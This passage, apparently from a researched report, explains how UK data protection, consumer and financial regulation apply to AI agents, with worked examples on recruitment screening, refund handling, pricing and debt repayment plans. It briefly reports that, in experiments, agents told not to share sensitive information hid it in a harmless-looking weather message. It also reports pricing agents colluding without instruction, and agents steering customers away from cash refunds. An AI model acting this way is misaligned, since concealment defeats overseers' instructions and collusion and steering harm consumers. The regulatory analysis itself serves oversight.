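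A decision is significant if it has a legal effect, such as the refusal of a visa or a benefit, or a similarly significant effect. The ICO's examples of the latter include refusing an online credit application and freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud. Recommending a film usually isn't significant. The same decision can affect some people much more than others, and an organisation that can't confidently tell who is significantly affected should apply the safeguards to everyone. Under Article 22A the effect doesn't have to be harmful, although the Act's parallel rules for the police cover only adverse effects.

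### Meaningful human involvement

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A decision can therefore be solely automated even if a person clicked the final button. The Act does not define "meaningful". It says only that anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their reliability or performance at work.

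The same section of the Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if no human has "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An approval button would be enough to provide that opportunity, whereas everyone else needs a person to make real use of it.

Under the ICO's draft guidance, a human reviewer should assess a decision while the assessment can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change the decision. The reviewer should have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

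The choice of "should" matters because the ICO uses "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice, as Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. It uses "must" for two points: human involvement has to be active, not a token gesture, and it has to come before the organisation applies the decision, while the outcome can still change.

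This rules out several common arrangements. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement. Spot checks are not sufficient, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. A person on the loop would therefore not be meaningfully involved in the decisions they let pass without looking, and neither would someone who reads the log the next morning.

The ICO's criteria do not mention how long a reviewer should spend on each case. A reviewer could have the right powers and training but only ten seconds for each case. The duty to take the relevant data into account implies that this is too short for most files.

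### Sensitive data and the four safeguards

A stricter rule applies to special category data, such as information about health, ethnicity, religion or trade union membership. Article 22B bars software from taking a significant decision alone if the decision relies even partly on such data, unless one of two conditions is met. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. The second is that the decision meets a test of substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

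The word "partly" creates a particular risk for agents. The ICO warns in its January 2026 report on agentic AI (in the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*) that an agent may infer sensitive facts that nobody asked it to consider. If a recruitment agent reads a two-year gap in a CV as a sign of illness and lowers the applicant's score, the stricter rule would apply even though the employer never asked about health. The ICO says organisations should assess beforehand whether their system could draw such inferences. If it could, they should either make sure they have valid legal grounds or consider restricting the system's ability to do so.

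Article 22C applies to every significant decision that software takes alone using personal data, whether or not the data is sensitive. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act places breaches of Articles 22B and 22C in the UK GDPR's higher tier of fines.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also in draft, explains what these duties involve. The information must be about the particular decision, so a general privacy notice is not enough. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the system used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. The organisation should use a system that can produce an audit trail of the key points in the decision. The organisation has a month to act on a challenge, or up to three months if the case is complex.

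Human involvement happens before a decision takes effect and can take the decision outside these rules, while human intervention happens afterwards, when someone asks for a person to review the decision. The ICO expects the person who intervenes to have much the same powers and training as someone involved beforehand, and to consider any new evidence provided by the person who asked for the review. It also tells organisations to monitor the results of these reviews, since frequent reversals may mean the system is performing badly.

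### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to find warehouse supervisors and wants to interview 20 of the 320 applicants. The agent looks up each applicant online, scores them against the job description, emails rejections to 300 and books interviews with the other 20.

| Step | What the agent does | Is it a significant decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Collects public information about every applicant | Usually not, because the agent reaches no conclusion about anyone. It could be if the agent drops people as a result of what it finds |
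| Scoring | Rates each applicant's suitability out of 100 | The score is profiling. It amounts to a decision if it settles the outcome in practice |
| Rejecting | Emails 300 people to turn them down | Yes, because it closes off a job opportunity |
| Inviting | Books interviews with 20 people | Probably, because it affects their job prospects, even though the effect is good |

If a manager sets a fixed filter, such as removing anyone without a forklift licence, the manager has made that decision and the agent carries it out. But if the agent can also accept "equivalent experience", it has to judge the applicants itself.

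Scoring is the hardest step to classify, because whether a decision is solely automated depends on what people do with the scores. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* reports on discussions with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and concludes that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. According to its chapter on *Meaningful human involvement*, most of the employers said their tools only supported decisions, since hiring managers reviewed the scores on a dashboard and chose candidates by hand. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the lower-scoring candidates.

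These employers volunteered to take part and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings don't show how common the practice is across the economy. The report also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

The retailer might respond by putting a human in the loop, requiring a manager to press "approve" before the agent sends the 300 rejections it has prepared. The approval comes at the right time, and the manager has the authority to refuse, but whether the manager is meaningfully involved depends on what they do before pressing the button.

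If the manager scans the names and scores and approves the whole batch, the rejections are still solely automated. The ICO describes a very similar case, in which a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping and treats the rejections as solely automated.

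If the manager opens only 30 of the 300 files and studies them properly, those 30 decisions may pass the test, but the other 270 do not. If the manager reads every applicant's answers and CV, weighs the agent's recommendation and sometimes overrules it, all 300 should pass. At three minutes a file, that would take 15 hours, a large part of the time the retailer hoped to save.

A manager can approve a whole batch with one click, but the test of human involvement applies to each person in it. Even a manager who opens every file may give the score too much weight because of automation bias, and an observer might not be able to tell. A record of how often the manager disagreed with the agent, and why, would be better evidence of involvement than a record that the manager opened the files.

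The ICO says that employers must either involve a person properly in every decision or accept that the decisions are automated and that the safeguards apply. For many employers the second option will take less staff time. If reviewing a challenged rejection takes 20 minutes, the retailer would have to receive more than 45 challenges, from 15% of the rejected applicants, before the reviews took longer than the manager's 15 hours. The retailer would also have to explain each rejection, but software could draft most of the explanations. The reviews may come too late to help applicants, because the retailer has a month to respond and could fill the posts in that time.

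An agent that works in stages raises a further problem, because the Act refers to "a decision" and the agent's early steps can shape the outcome without deciding it. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, the ICO opened a call for evidence on agentic AI in October 2026, and one of its 30 requests concerned how logging could support lawful decisions made in several stages.

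### Responsibility in a chain of suppliers

The retailer probably didn't build its agent. A recruitment platform may have supplied it, using a model from an AI company, and the agent may use another firm's agent to check qualifications. Data protection law distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. The controller must meet the duties in Article 22C, even when someone else takes the decision for it. If the retailer is the controller, it can't tell a rejected applicant to take the matter up with the platform.

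The ICO said in its January report that agents are not legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. It accepts that developers and deployers don't fully control how an agent behaves, but they do decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. Richard Nevinson of the ICO said in October that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

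Each supplier's role is harder to determine. A platform that only follows the retailer's instructions appears to be a processor. If it also uses the applications to improve its own product, it is probably a controller for that use, because the purpose is its own. Agents make these roles less stable because they may seek out new data or pass it to other agents in ways neither company planned. The ICO lists the allocation of these roles as a new risk of agentic AI and says it will be essential to identify at least one controller. In its October call for evidence, the ICO asked what developers should tell deployers about these roles, which suggests it has not settled the details.

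In the meantime, Mondaq's legal commentary *ICO tech futures report* advises companies to allocate roles at every layer of the chain and to set out in contracts who handles security, people's rights and data breaches. But the ICO's November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), says that organisations need evidence of their suppliers' data sources, purposes and controls, and shouldn't rely only on labels or contractual assurances. Before buying the product, the retailer should therefore ask to see what the agent records about a rejection.

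### What data an agent may use

The January report also covers the information agents use. In the closing chapter, *Next steps*, the ICO tells readers not to treat the report as guidance or an explanation of its regulatory expectations. But the principles the report discusses, such as purpose limitation and accuracy, are already law.

Purpose limitation means that an organisation must have a clear purpose for using personal data and must tell people what it is. The ICO is concerned that companies will define an agent's purpose broadly so that it covers anything the agent might do. For example, "supporting recruitment" could cover almost any search about an applicant. A narrower purpose, such as "assessing applications for this post", would give the retailer a basis for deciding which searches to allow.

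Data minimisation follows from this, because the organisation may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. It should not give an agent access to data just because it might be useful later. Some of the companies and experts the ICO consulted argued that agents work better with more context, while others wanted users to choose in advance what an agent can see. The ICO compares the control it wants to the security principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the access its task requires. The recruitment agent may need to read CVs but has no obvious need for the retailer's customer database.

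Accuracy is a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots because an agent acts on its mistakes and may store them. The report describes "cascading hallucinations", in which an agent generates a plausible but false claim and passes it to other agents or databases. An error in an agent's memory can affect many later decisions. In the ICO's example, a lettings company's agent assesses a prospective tenant using incorrect information. If the agent can draw on a vast number of sources, the company may struggle to find where the error came from and correct its effects.

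The law requires technical and organisational measures to keep personal data secure. An attacker could distort an agent's goals, manipulate its reasoning or plant false data in its memory. The report also identifies a risk from inside the organisation, as staff may create an agent for a single task and delete it before the data protection officer, who monitors compliance, knows it existed.

The ICO's report sets out four scenarios for agents' capability and adoption two to five years ahead, but doesn't say which is most likely. Oversight would be hardest in a future with many highly capable agents. The ICO says it is unclear whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents, and suggests they may need agents to supervise other agents. The experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues show that organisations can't assume this will work.

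### Draft guidance and a code still to come

The detailed account of what a reviewer should do comes from a draft of the ICO's updated guidance on automated decisions, on which it consulted from 31 March to 29 May (ICO, 2026). The ICO will withdraw the previous version once it has finalised the new one, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A mid-2026 list of ICO guidance in development gave winter 2026 as the publication date, and on 13 November the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The wording could change, but the Act is already in force, so organisations can't wait for the final text before they comply.

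The statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is further away. The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the government was still drafting the regulations that would require the ICO to write the code. The law firm Edwin Coe has since written, in *AI and recruitment*, that the ICO has a statutory duty to produce it. The draft guidance and the call for evidence, which closed on 20 November, will both inform the code. Until the ICO publishes it, the draft guidance is the best indication of what the code will require of a reviewer. The ICO also plans dedicated guidance on agentic AI in 2026/27.

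### The argument over the 2025 changes

Supporters of the new rules say the old ones discouraged useful automation. Kirsop, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UK AI code facilitate automated decision making*, called the old rules "cumbersome and hard to navigate" and welcomed the reduced need for consent. According to the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), automated decisions can be faster and more consistent, organisations can audit the criteria behind them, and small firms can use them to expand. Research on human supervision offers another argument for the change. If reviewers usually accept the machine's recommendations, requiring every organisation to employ a reviewer may protect people less than giving them a clear explanation and a working appeal.

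According to Chambers' *What did the UK mean by smart data use*, businesses lobbied for some time to change the rules on automated decisions, often without realising that such decisions were already legal and needed human oversight only in some circumstances.

While the bill was before Parliament, civil society groups argued that it removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where the decision used sensitive data. They also saw it as a missed opportunity to strengthen the safeguards and opposed letting ministers redefine central terms by regulation.

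The loss of the general right matters most to people who are unlikely to complain. Under the old law, an organisation could automate a decision only if an exception applied. Now it can usually do so without one, and the person affected has to seek a review. The ICO notes that children, some disabled people and people in financial difficulty may be less able to understand or challenge automated decisions.

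The objection to ministers' powers is also serious. Under Article 22D, ministers can add to the safeguards or rule that particular measures don't satisfy them, but they can't use this power to amend Article 22C. There is no similar protection against their power over definitions, which lets them specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement, and decisions that do or do not have a similarly significant effect. If ministers specified that approving a batch of rejections was meaningful involvement, the 300 applicants would lose all four safeguards, although Article 22C itself would not have changed. Ministers could equally use the power to rule out batch approval. The argument for the power over definitions is that technology changes faster than Parliament can pass Acts.

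In reply, the government points largely to protections in the Act. A stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, the four safeguards apply to every solely automated significant decision, and both Houses of Parliament must approve any regulations under Article 22D, though they can't normally amend them. During the bill's passage, the government also committed to making regulations requiring the ICO to write a code. This answers part of the criticism, but organisations gained their new freedom in February 2026 and the code has not yet appeared.

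The safeguards also depend on enforcement when an organisation ignores a challenge. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* reported that the ICO faced a threat of legal action for allegedly ignoring thousands of data protection complaints. Critics compared its new way of sorting complaints to a "digital bin".

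## Businesses that use AI agents to deal with consumers

Much of what an AI agent does for a shop's customers probably falls outside the data protection rules on automated decisions. Refusing a £40 refund or misquoting a delivery charge is unlikely to count as a significant decision, but consumer law covers both. The main advice on how it applies is the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), which came out on 9 March alongside the CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026).

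The advice starts from the rule that a business answers for an AI agent's actions just as it would for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. If a shop's bought-in agent invents a returns deadline, the shop can't send the customer to the supplier. The shop may be able to recover its losses from the supplier, depending on their contract. The CMA suggests that businesses talk to suppliers about compliance when they buy an agent, and the law firm Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* recommends staying in touch with them afterwards about updates the agent needs.

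The CMA's guidance is not legally binding (RPC, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026), but the consumer law it explains is.

### The law behind the guidance

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits unfair commercial practices. These include misleading statements, omissions of important information and aggressive pressure, if they are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Giving up a valid refund claim can be such a decision. The CMA can act whether or not the business meant to mislead anyone, so a retailer can't defend itself by saying that nobody told its AI agent to give wrong answers.

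Consumers also have statutory rights that no shop policy can remove. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a buyer can usually reject faulty goods within 30 days and get a full refund. Regulations from 2013 let people cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery, even if nothing is wrong with the goods. A shop that promises more, such as 60 days to return anything unused, has to keep its promise. An agent that handles refunds therefore has to work out which of these overlapping rules applies to each customer.

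The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to compensate customers. Ashurst's *Free agent?* notes that this applies whether a person or an AI system misled the customer. Actual fines have been much lower than the maximum. Cochrane's *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) reports that the CMA had opened 20 investigations under its new powers by October 2026. Since April it had settled seven cases, imposed just over £11.8 million in fines and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress.

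None of the investigations that Cochrane describes concerns an AI agent's treatment of a customer. The closest is a case, opened in July, about how Microsoft told subscribers of changes to its Microsoft 365 plans, including new AI features. The CMA has therefore not yet applied its employee rule to an agent in a published decision. The CMA itself uses AI agents to look for breaches of consumer law, but they are probably better at finding misleading prices on a public website than wrong answers in a private chat.

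### The CMA's four steps

The first step is to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI agent, which a business has to do only if knowing this might affect their decisions. The business also must not exaggerate what the agent can do.

Next, the business should train the agent to comply with the law. The CMA uses "train" broadly, to cover choosing the agent's data, writing its instructions and testing it before launch. The agent should respect customers' rights, obtain any consent the law requires, and avoid misleading people by leaving things out. For example, an agent that compares deals should disclose how much of the market it searched and any links with suppliers. A business that skips this work, or doesn't check that the agent's supplier has done it, may break the law.

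The third step is to monitor the agent. The CMA asks for "a human in the loop", but in its examples someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews the agent's conversations and decisions. That person doesn't have to approve each refund before the customer hears the result. This is usually called oversight after the event, and a business could follow the CMA's examples while its agent refuses hundreds of claims without anyone seeing them.

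Finally, the business should fix problems quickly, for example by changing the agent's instructions or the workflow around it. The CMA says speed matters most when an agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers.

These steps do not appear to have changed since March. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement issued by the four digital regulators on 30 October, covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The web page for the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* now carries a notice of the statement, which probably explains reports that the CMA revised its guidance that day. When Meta launched a personal agent in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) cited the guidance it had published "earlier this year" and repeated that the same consumer rules apply to new technology.

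### Errors, steering and over-reliance

In its research paper, the CMA argues that agents need this attention partly because one that gets a fact wrong may go on to cancel a contract or move money. Agents could also steer people towards choices that suit the business. For instance, a retailer's agent told to keep refund costs down might learn to offer a voucher without mentioning that the customer is entitled to cash. The more an agent knows about each customer, the harder such steering is to detect, because each customer gets a different conversation.

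The CMA also warns of over-reliance, where people who delegate more to agents may get worse at spotting mistakes and stepping in. The warning mainly concerns agents that work for consumers, but a customer could also miss a mistake when a shop's agent tells them, politely and with a reason, that their claim is out of time.

The paper offers little evidence of its own for these claims. Its three footnotes cite a textbook, a law firm's article and an IBM consumer study, and it reports no tests of agents. The concern about steering is the best supported, because the CMA has already taken action against websites that rushed buyers with false claims of urgency. Experiments on supervision support the concern about over-reliance, though participants were checking an agent's work, not shopping. In March 2026 the CMA found that most businesses still limited their agents to narrow tasks and often passed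 cases to staff.

### A refund agent that refuses valid claims

Companies already use agents for jobs such as handling refunds, as the law firm Cooley (2026) notes. In one of the CMA's examples, an agent doesn't always take account of a shop's extended returns policy. Suppose an online retailer gives customers 60 days to return unused goods, but its agent sometimes applies the 14-day legal minimum instead. The agent decides 1,000 requests a day and refuses 200, 40 of them wrongly.

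How many customers the error reaches depends on how the retailer looks for it.

| How the retailer checks | What it would find | Customers wrongly refused by then |
|---|---|---|
| Trial requests before launch, including returns on day 45 | The agent refuses returns it should accept | 0 |
| A review of 20 refusals at the end of each day | About four wrong refusals in the first sample | 40 |
| The same review once a week | About four wrong refusals in the first sample | 280 |
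| Complaints, if one customer in ten complains and a manager sees the pattern after 40 complaints | Many complaints about returns after day 14 | 400 |
| A report on refusal rates after 30 days | Refusals at 20%, when staff used to refuse 16% | 1,200 |

The daily review works well because it samples refusals. If the reviewer picked 20 cases from all 1,000 requests, the sample would contain no wrong refusals on about 44% of days. The reviewer also has to recognise the error, which is difficult when the logged reason is plausible, such as "return period expired". In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed only 39% of hidden defects. A reviewer who recognised wrong refusals at that rate would still catch at least one on about four days in five, provided they knew the retailer's policy.

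This sample would miss some errors. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that the deadline has passed and the customer leaves the chat, the system may record an enquiry, not a refusal. The retailer should sample abandoned conversations too. Refunds paid by mistake show up as losses, while wrongly refused refunds look like savings, so the retailer has a financial reason to look less hard for wrongful refusals than it should.

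A larger retailer with 10,000 requests a day could find the same error with the same sample of 20, but the agent would have wrongly refused 400 people by the end of the first day. The retailer could limit the damage by giving the agent a small share of requests at first and leaving the rest to staff. This would be a form of A/B testing, which the CMA suggests using before deployment. The difference in refusal rates between the agent and staff might reveal the problem.

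Once the retailer finds the error, it should first stop the agent from refusing claims, for example by sending all proposed refusals to staff. The agent can still approve claims. The retailer then has to find the cause. The extended policy may be missing from the documents the agent reads, or the agent may have both deadlines and choose between them inconsistently. After the fix, the retailer should repeat all its trial requests, since a new instruction about late returns could change how the agent treats faulty goods.

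The CMA's example ends with refined instructions and workflows, which help only future customers. Customers already refused a refund are still entitled to their money, and most don't know it. The retailer should search its records for refusals between day 15 and day 60, decide those cases again and pay the valid claims without waiting for complaints. If a weekly review found the problem and the average refund was £40, this would cost £11,200. Few customers would go to court over £40, so most would probably never be repaid without this search.

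### Pricing agents that collude without instruction

Customers can complain about a refused refund, but they are much less likely to notice if agents keep prices high across a whole market. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes several ways this could happen. Rivals might agree to fix prices and use software to enforce the agreement, as two sellers of posters on Amazon did in a 2016 case. They might also share sensitive information through a common pricing tool. In March 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into whether hotels did this through a tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law*.

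Agents might also learn to coordinate without anyone telling them to. Suppose two shops buy a kettle for £20 and sell it for £30. If one cuts its price to £27 and the other takes a day to respond, the first gets a day of extra sales. But if the second shop's agent matches the cut within a minute, the first shop gains almost no customers and earns £3 less on each kettle. An agent that learns from its results may learn that cutting prices lowers its profit, and both shops stay at £30, even though the agents have exchanged nothing except public prices.

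The evidence on collusion between AI agents comes mostly from simulations. The CMA cites work by Fish and colleagues, in which pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level, and the wording of their instructions affected the result. Keppo and colleagues found that a larger and more varied group of agents was less likely to collude. In another experiment, agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. Only a few studies use data from real markets, and the CMA says researchers have not reached a consensus.

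The law against collusion may not cover the two kettle shops. The main ban, in the Competition Act 1998, applies to agreements and "concerted practices", in which businesses knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. Bristows applies the CMA's employee rule to pricing agents, but this doesn't bring the shops under the ban, since an employee who simply matched a rival's public prices would not normally break the law either. The CMA can still open a market investigation, a broad inquiry into how well competition is working, without proving that the firms had any understanding. This can lead to changes in the market but not to fines for past prices. For illegal collusion, companies face fines of up to 10% of annual turnover, and individuals risk disqualification as directors or a criminal conviction.

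A firm can start by checking its pricing agent's inputs, particularly whether a shared tool draws on a rival's confidential data. The CMA also suggests testing how the agent responds to differently worded instructions and adding an explicit ban on collusion. The firm could then look for margins that rise when costs and demand haven't changed, or for price cuts that the agent abandons as soon as a rival matches them. It could also run the agent against a copy of itself in a simulated market and see where prices settle. None of these signs would prove collusion, and a firm that earns more because of its agent has little reason to look for them. The CMA therefore screens markets itself and offers rewards of up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels.

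### Limits of the comparison with employees

Comparing an agent to an employee settles who is responsible to the customer, but it is a poor guide to supervision. If a retailer had 20 people each handling 50 refund requests a day, one who misread the returns policy might wrongly refuse about two customers a day, and a colleague might notice and correct them. An agent with the same misunderstanding would apply it to all 1,000 requests, with no colleague who reads the policy differently to notice the mistake.

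An employer can also warn or dismiss someone who keeps breaking the rules, and most employees adjust their behaviour to avoid this. An agent has no job to lose, so any deterrent has to work on the people who choose it, write its instructions and decide how often to check it. The CMA asks for reviewers with appropriate experience but doesn't tell businesses to name a person who can switch the agent off. A retailer would be wise to name one anyway, because a reviewer who finds wrong refusals on a Friday evening needs to know who can act on them.

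In some respects an agent is easier to supervise than a person. A retailer can test it on a thousand requests before customers use it, keep a record of every conversation, and correct an error everywhere at once. But the supplier can also change the agent everywhere at once, for example by replacing the underlying model. Earlier test results may then no longer apply, so the retailer's contract should require notice of such changes.

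The comparison is also uncertain in law. Bristows asks whether an AI agent is an "agent" in the legal sense, since it has no legal personality. This makes little difference to a refund, because the retailer itself owes the money. It could matter if the agent offers a customer a sofa at half price without permission. An employer may have to honour such a deal if the employee who made it appeared to have the authority to do so, but it is less clear how a court would apply this reasoning to software. The retailer can avoid most such disputes by setting a maximum discount in the checkout system, where the agent can't override it.

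## AI agents inside banks, insurers and investment firms

Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank, insurer or investment firm must name a person who answers for each important part of its business. A retailer has to answer for an AI agent that refuses refunds, but consumer law doesn't require it to name the manager in charge of the agent. Under the Consumer Duty, the FCA looks at how financial firms' customers fare in practice. Both regimes predate AI agents, but according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the financial regulators do not propose to write AI-specific rules because they consider that these regimes, along with rules on outsourcing, resilience and the use of models, already cover AI.

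### How the regime makes managers responsible

Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators found it hard to hold bank executives to account for failures none of them had personally approved. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other firms the FCA authorises since 2019. A regulator must approve senior managers before they start, and each has a written statement of the parts of the business they are responsible for. Below that level, firms must certify every year that certain staff, such as mortgage advisers, are fit to do their jobs. Nearly everyone at these firms must follow conduct rules, such as acting with due skill, care and diligence.

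Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator can fine a senior manager when something goes wrong, but first it has to prove three things. The firm must have broken a rule, the manager must have been responsible for the activity at the time, and the manager must have failed to take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach.

In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank properly supervised the platform's supplier. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who accepts a supplier's assurances about an AI agent without checking them could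 be in a similar position.

Under the conduct rules, a senior manager must also take reasonable steps to delegate only to "an appropriate person" and must oversee how that person does the work. An AI agent is not a person, so the safest reading is that the manager delegates to whoever runs the agent and must supervise them. It is less clear which senior manager is responsible, because the regime has no dedicated role for AI and one agent may use the technology chief's systems to do the lending chief's work within limits set by the risk chief. Unless the firm settles this in advance, each of them may believe that another is responsible.

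### The Consumer Duty's test of outcomes

The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, has three general rules. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA clarifies expectations on the consumer duty* (2026) summarises them as acting in good faith, avoiding foreseeable harm and supporting customers to pursue their financial objectives. The FCA then looks at results in four areas: product and service design, price and value, customers' understanding of what they are buying, and the support they get afterwards.

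Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes new webpage about the Consumer Duty* (2026) describes the Duty as going beyond compliance checklists. If customers repeatedly get poor results, a firm can't satisfy the Duty just by showing that staff followed the procedure. The firm must do what a prudent firm in the same business would do, given what it knew or ought to have known, but the Duty doesn't promise every customer a good result.

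The Duty therefore doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI agent dealt with the customer. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters in December 2025 that the regulator would apply both regimes to agentic AI (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, The Star, 2025). She said the new risks came mainly from "the ability for something to be done at pace". The consultancy Grant Thornton similarly takes the FCA's own review of AI to mean that firms remain responsible for customer outcomes even when an AI system acts autonomously (*Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*).

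### A repayment plan that no employee approved

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to arrange repayment plans for customers who have fallen behind on their credit cards. The agent asks about income and spending, proposes a monthly payment between £20 and £200, and sets up the plan if the customer agrees. The bank has told it to clear arrears quickly, so it tends to propose payments close to the most that people say they can afford. A customer with £110 left at the end of a normal month agrees to pay £110, then has to pay for a car repair and misses the second payment.

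No employee approved this repayment plan, but the agent stayed within its limits and the customer agreed. Neither fact would be enough to satisfy the FCA under the Consumer Duty. People in arrears often have unexpected bills and may agree to almost anything to end a difficult conversation, so a prudent lender would foresee that plans with no slack will fail. A pattern of failed plans that the bank could have noticed would probably prove a breach, though a single failure would not. Without waiting for the FCA, the customer can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

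The senior manager in charge of collections is not automatically at fault for the plan, but can't avoid responsibility just because they never saw it. The FCA would have to look at earlier decisions: who told the agent to clear arrears quickly, who chose the £200 limit, whether anyone tested the agent with customers whose budgets were tight, and what the manager asked to see each month. The manager would have a good defence if they had asked for figures on failed plans and acted on them, but a weak one if they had received only a monthly count of arrears cleared, because that count might look excellent while customers were getting into more trouble.

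This is harder because failures show up late. If the agent sets up 4,000 plans a month and 21% fail by the second payment, compared with 12% when staff did the job, each month's plans will include 360 extra failures. The bank can't see them until the second payments fall due, about two months after launch. By then the agent has set up 8,000 plans, and about 720 more of them will fail than if staff had set them up. Trials before launch wouldn't reveal the problem, because test customers don't make payments. A manager could find it much sooner by checking each day what share of plans leave the customer with less than, say, £50 to spare.

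The FCA already expects firms to do some monitoring of this kind. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) describes a review the FCA published in July 2026 of how firms track customer outcomes. Smaller firms may track only a few measures, as long as they can show how they spot and deal with harm to customers. For the repayment agent, the two figures above might be enough to start with.

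### How much autonomy firms give their agents

The best evidence on how financial firms use agents is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. It was their fourth survey on AI and received 196 responses, 105 of them to the full version with detailed questions about agents. Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The survey sorted agents into four grades.

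| Grade | What the agent does | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Supports a decision that a person makes | 80% | 84 |
| Constrained execution | Carries out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy | Acts, but needs a person's sign-off for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy | Starts and carries out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

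The shares add up to 150% because firms could report several grades. A bank, for example, might have one agent that summarises loan files for staff and another that resets passwords by itself. The survey also counted firms rather than agents or actions, so a firm with one small password agent has the same weight as one with hundreds of agents handling claims.

The 2% figure, prominent in press coverage such as DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), is less reassuring than it first appears. An agent can take an action that nobody approved without having broad autonomy. The repayment agent would count as constrained execution, because it chooses a figure within a fixed range and then acts. Nearly half the firms had such agents. The survey's categories don't capture how tightly an agent's rules are written, which determines how much they restrain it.

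The agents' tasks are more reassuring. DIGIT reports that coding and office productivity were the most common uses. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, though this would rise to 34% if firms carried out their plans. For sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, at most 9% of firms used agents or planned to in the coming year.

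None of these figures describes the whole sector. The survey was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), and the two regulators presented the results as evidence about the firms that took part. Firms with agents to report may have been more willing to fill in the long version, which would push up the 80% figure. Comparisons over time are also unreliable. The share of firms using any kind of AI was 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but the earlier survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), had only 118 respondents and a different mix of firms.

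### Strong controls before launch, weaker ones after

The survey's findings on controls are more worrying than its findings on autonomy. Almost all firms (94%) had firm-wide policies, principles or standards on AI, and over 90% used human sign-off before launching a system. But only about half monitored their systems live, and fewer than half had an incident playbook, which sets out who does what when a system fails.

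Sign-off before launch suits ordinary software, which mostly keeps behaving as it did at launch. An agent's behaviour may change because it deals with new customers and new requests, or because its supplier changes the underlying model. In the repayment example, the person signing off could have read every test result and still approved the agent. About half of these firms might then have learned of the failed plans only from complaints or a quarterly report.

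A missing playbook matters most in the first few hours. If an analyst at the bank notices the failures on a Thursday afternoon, someone has to decide whether to stop the agent, who will deal with the customers already waiting, and whether to tell the FCA. A playbook can authorise the head of collections to stop the agent without asking anyone. Without one, the analyst may spend Friday looking for someone to make the decision while the agent sets up another 190 plans.

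Firms also know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. In the survey, 77% reported deep knowledge of their in-house systems and 24% reported deep knowledge of bought-in ones. According to DIGIT, bought-in systems made up 39% of all the AI systems in the survey, but 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. A third of respondents said limited transparency was holding back their use of external systems.

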